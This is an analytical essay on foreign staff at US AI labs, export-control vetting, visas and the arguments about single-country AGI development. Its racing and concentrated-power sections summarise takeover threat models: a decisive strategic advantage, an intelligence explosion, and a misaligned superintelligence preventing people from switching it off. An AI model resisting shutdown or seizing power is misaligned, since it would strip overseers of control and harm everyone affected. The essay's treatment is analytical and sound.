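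About a week before the letter, another part of the administration had offered to help labs keep their foreign staff. Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. That deadline fell in early October. The agencies could help companies to vet their personnel, share intelligence about threats and protect data centres. Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen senior officials but not to the commerce secretary, which may help to explain why the two policies fitted together so poorly.

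Khawam and Schnabel want labs and the government to build on the offer of vetting. They start from the technology control plan, in which a company that handles controlled technology sets out who may see it and how the company will protect it. BIS already publishes guidance on these plans, which includes screening of personnel. AI labs would need to adapt the record-keeping. A defence contractor can log who opened which file, but a model can generate controlled information that nobody had stored in a file, so a lab should log employees' prompts and the model's responses.

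How closely a lab vetted someone would depend on how much harm that person's access could do:

| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Check of legal status and of government screening lists |
| Use of unreleased models, or tests of their cyber and weapons-related abilities | Review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Ability to move model weights or disable safeguards | More rigorous scrutiny; for the most sensitive roles, a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks modelled on government security clearances |

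The review of contacts comes from the American rules on arms exports, under which nationality alone does not rule a person out. An employer looks for regular travel to the countries concerned, business or financial ties there, and continuing contact with their agents or nationals. This is much fairer than a blanket ban, but it would still affect Chinese researchers most. For example, someone who phones her parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. The middle group could also be large, because testing unreleased models is an ordinary part of research at a frontier lab.

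Khawam and Schnabel acknowledge several drawbacks. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because an employee should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a few sensitive jobs. Either change would make vetting easier for the lab, but employees could lose access to their work for reasons they never learn.

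Vetting would not remove the need for licences either. Chinese nationals have no exception like the one for partner countries, so a lab would have to apply for a separate licence for each Chinese employee whose job involved controlled technology, and keep them away from that work while the application was pending. The arms-export rules are stricter still, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. A lab can't always predict which set of rules will cover a model's answer, so Khawam and Schnabel expect that it might have to exclude these employees from some weapons-related tests. Chinese researchers with green cards would generally be exempt.

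Vetting would probably burden a lab with many foreign researchers much less than a ban would. But vetting would not have kept Fable 5 online in June. Anthropic shut the models down because it could not tell foreign customers from American ones, and Lutnick's first letter made no exception for employees who had passed a background check. Khawam and Schnabel therefore also want the government to publish a framework for sensitive access by foreign staff, so that labs don't have to infer from letters to individual companies when they need a licence.

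## What do researchers from other countries inside American labs object to?

Foreign researchers at American labs have objected to statements that treat their home countries as enemies, and to visa rules that make it risky to travel or lose a job. Some lab staff also object to working for the US military, though there is little evidence that foreigners feel this more strongly than Americans. The public record consists of a few resignations, some open letters and anonymous interviews. It is too limited to show what most foreign staff think, and the people with the least secure visas have the most reason to stay quiet.

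### China as an "adversarial nation"

The clearest case is Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025, after just under a year. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", singling out a recent announcement that, by his account, called China an "adversarial nation". He called the other 60% "more complicated" and said he could not explain most of it because it involved internal information. He also wanted experience at more than one lab, since Anthropic had been his only job in AI and, he pointed out, core researchers no longer publish papers from which outsiders could learn.

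Yao had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and taken his doctorate at Stanford. At Anthropic he worked on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and Yao says on his website that some of this research went into Claude 3.7. (A different Yao Shunyu works at the Chinese company Tencent, as Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) points out.)

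His post is limited evidence, because more than half of his reasons for leaving are unknown and he still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to start in AI. He also moved to another American company, so he is unlikely to have objected to working on American AI as such. He believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with the statement about China, but gave no evidence for this. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, a New York Times report by Metz and Tan, quotes his post but no reply from Anthropic.

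An executive who calls China an adversary presumably means its government. But a Chinese employee has some reason to take it personally, because export rules depend on nationality and some lawyers propose vetting that would look at contacts back home.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Anthropic too often merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States and its leading labs should keep a decisive advantage over China. A researcher could join Anthropic because of the first claim and still object to the second. Yao did not say whether he held this position.

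Talk of an adversary also fits badly with how AI researchers work. Metz and Tan cite a study by alphaXiv, a company that helps people follow AI research, that found more collaboration between the United States and China since 2018 than between any other two countries. Seven of the 11 scientists whom Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab were born in China. New hires in Meta's AI division often hear a joke that they should know two languages, the company's programming language Hack and Mandarin. Yet Metz and Tan also describe growing anti-China sentiment in Silicon Valley, where many people fear that Chinese nationals could pass secrets to Beijing.

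People who defend Chinese researchers often appeal to the same rivalry. Helen Toner, the interim executive director of CSET, told the New York Times that a wider crackdown on Chinese talent was "seen as a real threat to US companies' edge in AI". This may be the argument most likely to persuade Washington, but its case for Chinese researchers is that they help the United States stay ahead of China. Someone who shares Yao's objection might not find that very reassuring.

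### Visas and the fear of travelling

Chinese researchers told Metz and Tan that they often have trouble getting visas and are wary of leaving the United States in case officials do not let them back in. Researchers who avoid travel could miss a conference or a parent's funeral. Metz and Tan do not name the researchers or say how many there were. Business Insider reported that Google had warned staff with US visas against international travel because of delays at embassies.

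In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new petitions for H-1B visas, mainly those for workers outside the United States. Employers had typically paid between $2,000 and $5,000. The administration said it wanted to stop abuse of the programme and the undercutting of wages, and to protect national security.

The fee probably affected frontier labs less than its size suggests. It did not apply to people already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs, according to Reuters' *Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee is unlawful, US judge rules* (2026). The immigration service had received only 85 payments by 15 February 2026, though that number leaves out any employers who gave up on hiring from abroad. Anthropic, with $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, could also afford the fee far more easily than a school could. Californian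 schools had become reluctant to recruit abroad, according to Davies and Mochernak's *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty* (2026). Among AI researchers, the fee mattered most to those hoping to join an American lab from abroad.

A federal court has since blocked the fee. A judge in Washington had rejected a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce in December 2025, but on 8 June 2026 Leo Sorokin, a federal judge in Boston, ruled for 20 Democratic state attorneys general. The government had argued that the fee was a penalty that the president could impose under his power to restrict the entry of foreigners. Sorokin held that it was a tax that Congress had never authorised. On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

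Trump nevertheless extended the measure in September until 21 September 2027. A federal judge in California then blocked enforcement, including under the extension, because the agencies had not followed required rulemaking procedures. The government has appealed both decisions. According to the Hindustan Times article *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*, officials began to approve some petitions without the payment, while others remained stuck. The fee was still blocked at the end of November 2026.

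Even if the government loses both appeals, it has other ways to make foreign workers' status less secure. Rahman (2026) lists several in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. The administration has proposed a separate fee of $103,265 on some H-1B petitions. It has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a programme that many employers must use to sponsor workers for green cards. It also wants to end the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay in the country after losing their jobs.

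The end of the grace period could matter more to lab staff than either fee. An American engineer who objects to a military contract can resign and then look for work, but an engineer on an H-1B visa would need to have another employer ready or leave the country almost at once. That would make a visa holder's threat to resign much less credible.

Speaking up online may also feel riskier than it used to. The State Department now reviews the online presence of every H-1B applicant and tells applicants to make their social media profiles public. It says the reviews help identify inadmissible applicants, including those who threaten national security or public safety. That purpose is narrower than policing opinion, but applicants can't be sure how an official will read a post that criticises the government.

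However, the administration has also proposed to favour higher-skilled and better-paid workers when it allocates visas, which would probably help a frontier lab's researchers at the expense of other applicants.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

In the October 2026 registration statement for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that its engagement with policymakers and its public statements on AI could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

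Companies list many things that might go wrong in these filings, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. Hindustan Times notes that the statement does not establish that the administration has begun or will begin any visa action against Anthropic's employees. But the company had reason for concern. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in June the Commerce Department's order had cut off the company's foreign staff from its newest models.

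Anthropic also warned investors that changes to immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep good people. It had made a similar point in a 2023 letter to immigration officials, blaming its hiring difficulties on a "domestic shortage of qualified STEM workers" and on the limits of the H-1B system (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*).

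The warning about targeted action is more troubling for foreign staff. A general visa rule would affect every lab, while targeted action would punish Anthropic's foreign employees, but not their American colleagues, for what the company had said about AI policy. Even an employee who fully agreed with Anthropic's position might wish the company would not state it publicly.

### Military work and limits that protect only Americans

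The ban on mass surveillance that Anthropic sought in its talks with the Pentagon covered only American citizens, according to Fortune (2026). When the talks failed, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines, the first of which rules out "mass domestic surveillance".

Neither company's limit on surveillance would protect people in other countries. The digital rights group EFF quotes contract language that bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". EFF objects that "unconstrained" is too vague to protect even Americans. But the words "U.S. persons" matter at least as much to foreign staff. In American surveillance law the term generally covers citizens and permanent residents, so it may leave out an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa and would normally leave out her family in France.

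Sam Altman, OpenAI's American chief executive, wrote that he had accepted that the US military would do "some amount of surveillance on foreigners" but still did not like it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI leadership defends deal with Pentagon as employees wait in limbo*. He also wrote that he knew foreign governments tried to do the same to the United States. Named statements on this point by foreign employees are hard to find.

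Nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines*, which summarises reporting by The Atlantic. But the surveillance limit they supported leaves most foreigners unprotected. The article does not give the signatories' nationalities, so some may have been foreigners who cared more about autonomous weapons or thought a limited rule was better than none.

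In 2018 hundreds of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Fortune (2026) compares this with the staff protest in 2026, when Google followed OpenAI and xAI in agreeing to let the US military use its models. Sofia Liguori's resignation in London is the most relevant named case, but she reportedly objected to the military work itself, and an American could have resigned for the same reason.

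A complaint specific to foreigners would be that an Indian researcher who dislikes a Pentagon contract cannot vote against the government that signed it, while an American colleague who does the same work can. This seems reasonable, although one vote gives the American very little influence over any particular contract. The bigger difference may be that elected officials have much more reason to care about how AI affects Americans in general than about its effects in India.

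If the government took charge of AGI development, the problem would become more serious, and foreign staff might have little chance to object from the inside. The Cairo Review essay considers a sudden takeover of the labs unlikely. It expects them to become more like defence contractors, privately owned but with classified work and security clearances. The United States normally reserves clearances for citizens, so many foreign researchers could lose access to the most advanced work. The essay also predicts that if employees revolt against defence work, policymakers may look for legal powers to get what they want. Staff who won an argument with their managers could therefore end up under more government control.

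### Whom researchers trust

An older survey covers AI researchers in general. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports the views of 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. A majority strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but respondents objected less to other military uses such as logistics.

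Zhang and colleagues ran the survey in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and sampled conference authors rather than lab staff. Opinions may have changed a great deal since then. Even so, the results give reason not to assume that researchers who distrust the American military would prefer China to lead, since the respondents distrusted Chinese companies too.

Some foreign researchers support American leadership. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a German who worked at OpenAI until 2024, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in developing superintelligence. He also expected the US government to take a central role in building it. A researcher from an allied democracy may find it easier to see American power as protection than someone whose country is the rival. However, Aschenbrenner and Yao are only two people and could have disagreed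 for many other reasons.

The large number of Chinese researchers who stay in the United States is not good evidence of support either, since people stay for their salaries, colleagues and children's schools as well as their politics.

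## Why might AGI development by one country be wrong or dangerous?

Critics of AGI development by one country make four main arguments, about legitimacy, concentrated power, racing and dependence. Someone could accept one and reject the rest. Some would apply just as strongly to an international project as to the United States.

### Legitimacy

1. People should have a say in decisions that could seriously affect their lives.
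2. Building AGI could seriously affect almost everyone's life.
3. If one country builds it, most people will have no say.
4. So one country should not build AGI without giving the rest of the world a say.

The first premise is a version of the all-affected principle, an idea from democratic theory. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) introduces it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texas billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries benefit, but others suffer worse storms and have no vote in Texas. One of the harmed countries eventually sends soldiers. The parallel with AGI is fairly close, since in both cases a private actor works under a government that foreigners cannot vote out.

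The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that giving a say to everyone affected by a decision was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could extend voting rights across national borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

The usual objection to the all-affected principle is that it would give everyone a vote on everything. The philosopher Robert Goodin more or less accepts this. He would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. He includes everyone possibly affected because who is actually affected depends on the outcome of the vote, which isn't known when deciding who can vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading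 is the only coherent one, but that it defeats the principle's original purpose of working out which people should make decisions together.

This is a good objection to the principle as a general theory of democracy, but AGI is an unusually easy case for the principle. Some theorists count only effects on especially important interests. If AGI could put much of the world out of work or change which countries can defend themselves, it would pass any reasonable threshold, while a planning dispute in Ohio would not. Another option is to weight votes. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses one rule under which a person's vote counts for more when the decision affects her more, and another that gives everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like. Under either rule, people outside the United States could have a large share of the vote on AGI without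 much influence over American schools.

Under the "all-subjected principle", only people who have to obey a government's laws should help to make them. This would give foreigners a much weaker claim, because American AI law mostly binds American companies. But Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of the principle, and think the all-affected principle has to supplement it anyway. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, explains that national electorates once seemed natural because people had their most frequent, wide-ranging and important dealings with those who lived nearby. That is less true now, and AGI could make it less true still. For example, a decision in San Francisco might matter more to an accountant in Lagos than anything her local council does.

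It is much harder to work out what "a say" should mean. There is no global electorate, and giving the Chinese government a vote is not the same as giving Chinese citizens one. Fung and Gray describe weaker kinds of influence, such as a right to speak or a duty on decision makers to review the effects on outsiders. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions open consultation as well as representation. If consultation is enough, the argument is easy to accept, but an American lab could hold one and then carry on as before. If people are entitled to a vote, the argument requires far more, and it also applies to a decision *not* to build AGI, since a ban would affect patients waiting for new treatments.

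Sam Altman has written that he wants the governance of AGI, as well as its benefits, to be "widely and fairly shared". *Democratising AI* (2023), which quotes him, defines legitimacy as people accepting that the process was fair and well considered, even if they dislike the result. Altman's phrase doesn't specify how much influence outsiders would need to reasonably accept the process.

The argument from legitimacy applies to AGI development by any single country, Switzerland as much as the United States. It also applies to a project run by a dozen democracies, because most of the world would still have no say. A global monopoly could meet this objection, but only if ordinary people had some real influence over the monopoly.

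### Concentrated power

1. Whoever controls the first AGI project will decide whom its systems obey.
2. AGI could lead to superintelligence so quickly that the project gains overwhelming power before anyone can stop it.
3. Nobody should have that much power without checks.
4. So it is dangerous for one country to get there first.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first two premises might come true. If developers can reliably make an AI system follow the goals they give it, they must still choose those goals and decide who settles unclear cases and who may change the rules. The obvious choice for these roles is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and any systems the AGI built.

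The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. If this went far enough, the project could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if no one had intended to create one. It could choose to share its power, for example by publishing the model weights, but nobody could force it to.

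Forethought gives no probability for this outcome. It calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely" and says we cannot rule out one that is fast, sustained and concentrated enough to lead to it. It also describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications are.

In a footnote to the version of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* posted for online discussion, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suppose, purely for illustration, that the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If leaders from *n* countries would have to conspire, the chance is 0.2 to the power of *n*, or 0.16% for four countries.

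This calculation is too optimistic in two ways. It treats the leaders as independent, but the same war or political movement could affect all four. If there were a 5% chance of something that turned all of them towards autocracy, the overall risk would be at least 5%. Also, *n* is the number of countries that would have to cooperate in a takeover, which may be smaller than the number of members. If one member ran the data centres and could ignore the others, *n* would be one and the risk would be back to 20%.

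A country might also come to dominate the world just by growing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that AGI would let a country turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, so that growth kept speeding up. In its simplest model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ has reached this size after time *t*, where *k* is a constant:

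Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

An economy's growth rate rises with its size, so the bigger country's lead widens. Suppose country A starts with twice the output of country B. By the time A has grown tenfold, B has grown by about 80%, and A is 11 times as large. When A has grown a hundredfold, B has not quite doubled, and A accounts for more than 99% of their combined output.

Forethought admits that this is unrealistic in many respects, and that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had AGI, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to pull away from the rest. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could give the United States that share, since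 Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. China's DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. To prevent copying, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales abroad. Forethought's essay concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks secrecy would become much easier once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know the secrets. That seems plausible for algorithms but less so for robots.

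In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not cancel nuclear deterrence. This is probably the best argument against the whole scenario. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost at once, without being able to test the operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide bombs in the attacker's own country. A huge economy would not make these obstacles much easier to overcome.

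I find that convincing for AI systems that are somewhat better than people. (The doubt is about systems far beyond that.)

Fearon is sceptical of arguments in which superintelligence can do anything the laws of physics allow, because if it could, no policy would protect anyone. He adds that no safeguard would then be strong enough for people to trust even their own government. So if he is wrong about the limits of AGI, the case against letting one government build it becomes stronger.

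Deterrence also leaves two gaps. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and even those that do could become economically irrelevant without being invaded. The weapons don't protect citizens from their own leaders either. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers and officials who will follow orders, and they sometimes refuse. Obedient AI systems could replace many of them. Democracies have a good record of limiting political power, but as one reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's post replied, they have never been tested in a situation where elected leaders could seize so much power so quickly.

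Private development would not avoid the problem, because a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a government to end up ruling the world, but only because its government could take it over. A takeover would produce a national project that officials had put together in a hurry.

The argument from power applies to any country, though the danger at home is greater where courts and legislatures are weak. It also applies to an international monopoly. Other countries could threaten a single leading state with war or withhold parts it needs to make chips, but they would find this harder to do to a consortium that contained the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a consortium of democracies, because they think going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens matters far more than going from there to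 representing everyone. This reasoning may not reassure the billions of people outside the consortium.

### Racing

1. If one country tries to reach AGI first, its rivals will fear what it could do with it.
2. Frightened rivals are likely to hurry, sabotage the leader or attack it.
3. All of these make a catastrophe more likely.
4. So one country's attempt to get AGI first endangers everyone, whether or not it succeeds.

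*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of this argument. It warns that a country starting a race could lose it, cause a war, or lose control of the AI.

At most one side can win a race to AGI, and it might not be the United States. This risk should worry Americans, but it gives someone in Brazil no particular reason to object, since she may have no more say over an American AGI than over a Chinese one.

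War could start in several ways. Armies that automate more of their decisions have less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead and would win. A government that believed it was about to fall permanently behind could also attack while it still had a chance. Taiwan's role in making AI chips adds to the danger, because China claims the island.

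Rendall and colleagues do not think such an attack is the obvious outcome, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. Fearon's argument is less reassuring than it might seem because, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, leaders act on what they believe AGI can do, even if it could never disarm a nuclear power.

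The third danger, losing control of the AI, is the one that past arms races did not have. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they often cannot tell why a system behaves well, and it may behave differently once it is in use. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could harm people just by taking resources they need, and preventing them from switching it off would help it achieve those goals. A race leaves less time to solve this problem, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. If several projects are close to success, what happens to everyone may depend on the least cautious one.

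How likely AI is to escape control remains disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though this does not mean they expected it to escape control.

Supporters of racing reply that if one country held back, a less careful rival would win. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would make AGI safer, because the United States could spend part of the lead on safety work and then negotiate from strength. This is a serious objection, since a developer with no rival close behind can slow down. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan works only if China waits quietly while America pulls ahead and Washington then uses its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

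Sarah Kreps makes a different objection in the collection on the AGI race. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But competitors have strong reasons to keep their best work secret, and reducing uncertainty between governments would not make an AI system easier to control.

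The triple-risk paper also contains some tension. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Yet Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least in public. If so, American talk of a race has not yet provoked the response predicted in the second premise. They reply that it still could, which is reasonable but makes their argument only a warning about what may happen.

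The argument applies to China as much as to the United States, and to any other country whose rivals take it seriously. For now it applies most directly to the United States, because American politicians and companies have done the most to promote the idea of a race. A coalition would not necessarily be safer. Forethought accepts that an international project without China could lead to racing or conflict. A single project that included every capable state would largely avoid this problem, but it would have the fewest outside checks on its power.

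### Dependence

1. Once AGI does much of an economy's work, losing access to it will be very costly.
2. If only one country has AGI, everyone else will have to get it from there.
3. The suppliers, or their government, could cut off access or keep most of the gains.
4. So every other country would be at the mercy of the one that built it.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that an American official can cut off foreign users within hours. Anthropic's customers could switch to older models, but a hospital system or tax office that ran on AGI might not have such an easy alternative.

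A supplier of AI labour could keep more of the gains if it faced less competition. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. If one company sold all the AI labour, it could charge monopoly prices and take most of the profit, but if several companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of it. Three rival American labs could therefore be a better deal for Germany than one international lab with no competitors, though the US government could still cut off Germany's access to all three at once.

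One objection is that countries already depend on one another for essential goods, usually without trouble. America's AI companies need Taiwanese chips, and the chipmakers need Dutch machines. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so even with AGI, the country would need foreign partners to produce physical goods. If the US government cut those partners off, American companies would lose revenue and might lose the customers to China.

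This is a good reply for the Netherlands, but not for a country like Malawi, which has nothing comparable to withhold. Even the Dutch position might not last. Forethought considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If growth were fast enough, the leading country could recover quickly and no longer need its old partners. It could also avoid the sudden loss by replacing them gradually.

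Some people think the answer to dependence on foreign AI is to publish models openly, since nobody can take back a file a country has already downloaded. TechRadar's *AI belongs to humanity, not superpowers*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the AI company Sentient, predicts that open-source AI will win whatever governments do, and warns that national rivalry could force smaller countries to choose sides. Sentient has a stake in open-source AI, and the prediction looks far too confident. An open model would reduce a country's dependence only if it were nearly as good as the closed ones and the country had enough chips to run it.

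The argument from dependence applies to any sole supplier, but it is especially strong against the United States today because most of the leading labs are there. It would be weaker if both the United States and China sold AGI, though that might mean a more dangerous race. An international project could guarantee access for its members, but other countries would be as dependent as before. MacAskill and Hadshar want outsiders to receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. States might try to agree on these terms before anyone has AGI, but the promises would be worth little if the project could later break them without consequences.

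## Why do some argue that the United States should lead alone or with allies?

People who want the United States to lead usually accept that AGI could make its owner dangerously powerful. They expect someone to build it anyway, and they think a democracy with a comfortable lead is the least dangerous owner. Some want the US government to take charge. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025), for example, recommends "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Others would leave the work to private companies and ask the government to keep China behind.

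Someone could accept only part of this case. A lead could allow more time for safety even if American leaders later misused AGI. A government project might keep secrets better than a start-up but make worse decisions.

### The entente and the two scenarios for 2028

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his version an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the main passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay critical of the idea. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries and offer a share of AI's benefits to those that supported its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would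 eventually do better by giving up the competition and taking the same offer. The quoted passage does not mention giving countries that join any control over the AI.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two ways the competition with China could go. In the good scenario, the United States has tightened its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American lab makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set the rules. In the bad scenario, the controls still have loopholes and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing gains a lot of influence without ever having the best model, because China puts AI to work in its economy and army faster than the United States does, and its cheap models and data centres spread through poorer countries.

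In its paper, Anthropic writes of "democracies" leading, but in its good scenario every frontier lab is based in the United States. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan help make the chips. Anthropic would profit from its own recommendations, which include promoting American AI exports and making it harder for Chinese competitors to train models. This is a reason to check the numbers, though it doesn't make the paper wrong.

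### Would a lead buy time for safety?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a two-year lead with a two-month one. Suppose AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, and the developers see warning signs that they want six months to investigate. With a two-year lead, they could stop and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead they would fall four months behind, so they would probably carry on. They could also use a long lead to move computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer.

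Anthropic similarly argues that if Chinese models are close behind, labs feel pressure to release products without proper testing and governments hesitate to regulate. It also argues that Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. An American government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about misuse, but they are weak evidence about which country would be better at controlling superintelligence.

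Even if the United States leads China, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete closely with one another, and each would be afraid to stop for six months if the others carried on. This is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting the government to bring the labs together. Anthropic's paper does not propose this, so it leaves the pressure between American companies in place.

Tegmark thinks that racing is a mistake even for the leader. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the competition for AGI a "suicide race" because he expects someone to build it before anyone knows how to control it, and then both sides lose. He would rather regulate AI as countries regulate medicines. Companies could sell "tool AI", which people can control, once it met national safety standards. AGI would not be allowed until its developers could give quantitative evidence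 that it was safe. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest and could then press other countries to follow.

Aschenbrenner answers that governments would be too tempted to cheat. During the Cold War, the Americans and the Soviets each had thousands of nuclear weapons, so secretly building some more would not have changed much. But a secret AGI project could give a country a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months were enough.

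This disagreement is mainly about two factual questions, whether anyone can control AGI and how long it would take to learn how. If nobody can control it, winning is worthless, and a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat. If a year or two of extra safety work would be enough, the winner could gain enormously. Governments don't know which is true, and this is a problem for Tegmark because a government that only hopes it could control AGI also has a reason to cheat. Aschenbrenner's difficulty is that a two-year lead is no use if the safety problem takes ten years to solve.

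### How far behind is China?

Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but acknowledges that this is uncertain. Stanford found that the top American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate because a small difference in test scores can take months to close.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner saw a clear way for China to catch up. It could build power stations much faster than the United States, steal American algorithms, and use its own chips, which he thought were good enough. He estimated that Huawei's AI chip was only two to three times worse for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He was unsure how many such chips China could make, but thought there was a reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years. The evidence in Anthropic's paper suggests that he was too optimistic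 about China's chips, at least so far. The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Chinese labs are surprisingly close to American ones, given how few chips China is said to have. Anthropic attributes this partly to their talent but mostly to smuggled chips, computing power rented in other countries, and "distillation attacks", in which a lab uses fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic thinks closing these loopholes could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it gives no calculation for that figure. The lead would be shorter if Chinese labs owe more of their progress to their own ideas than Anthropic believes.

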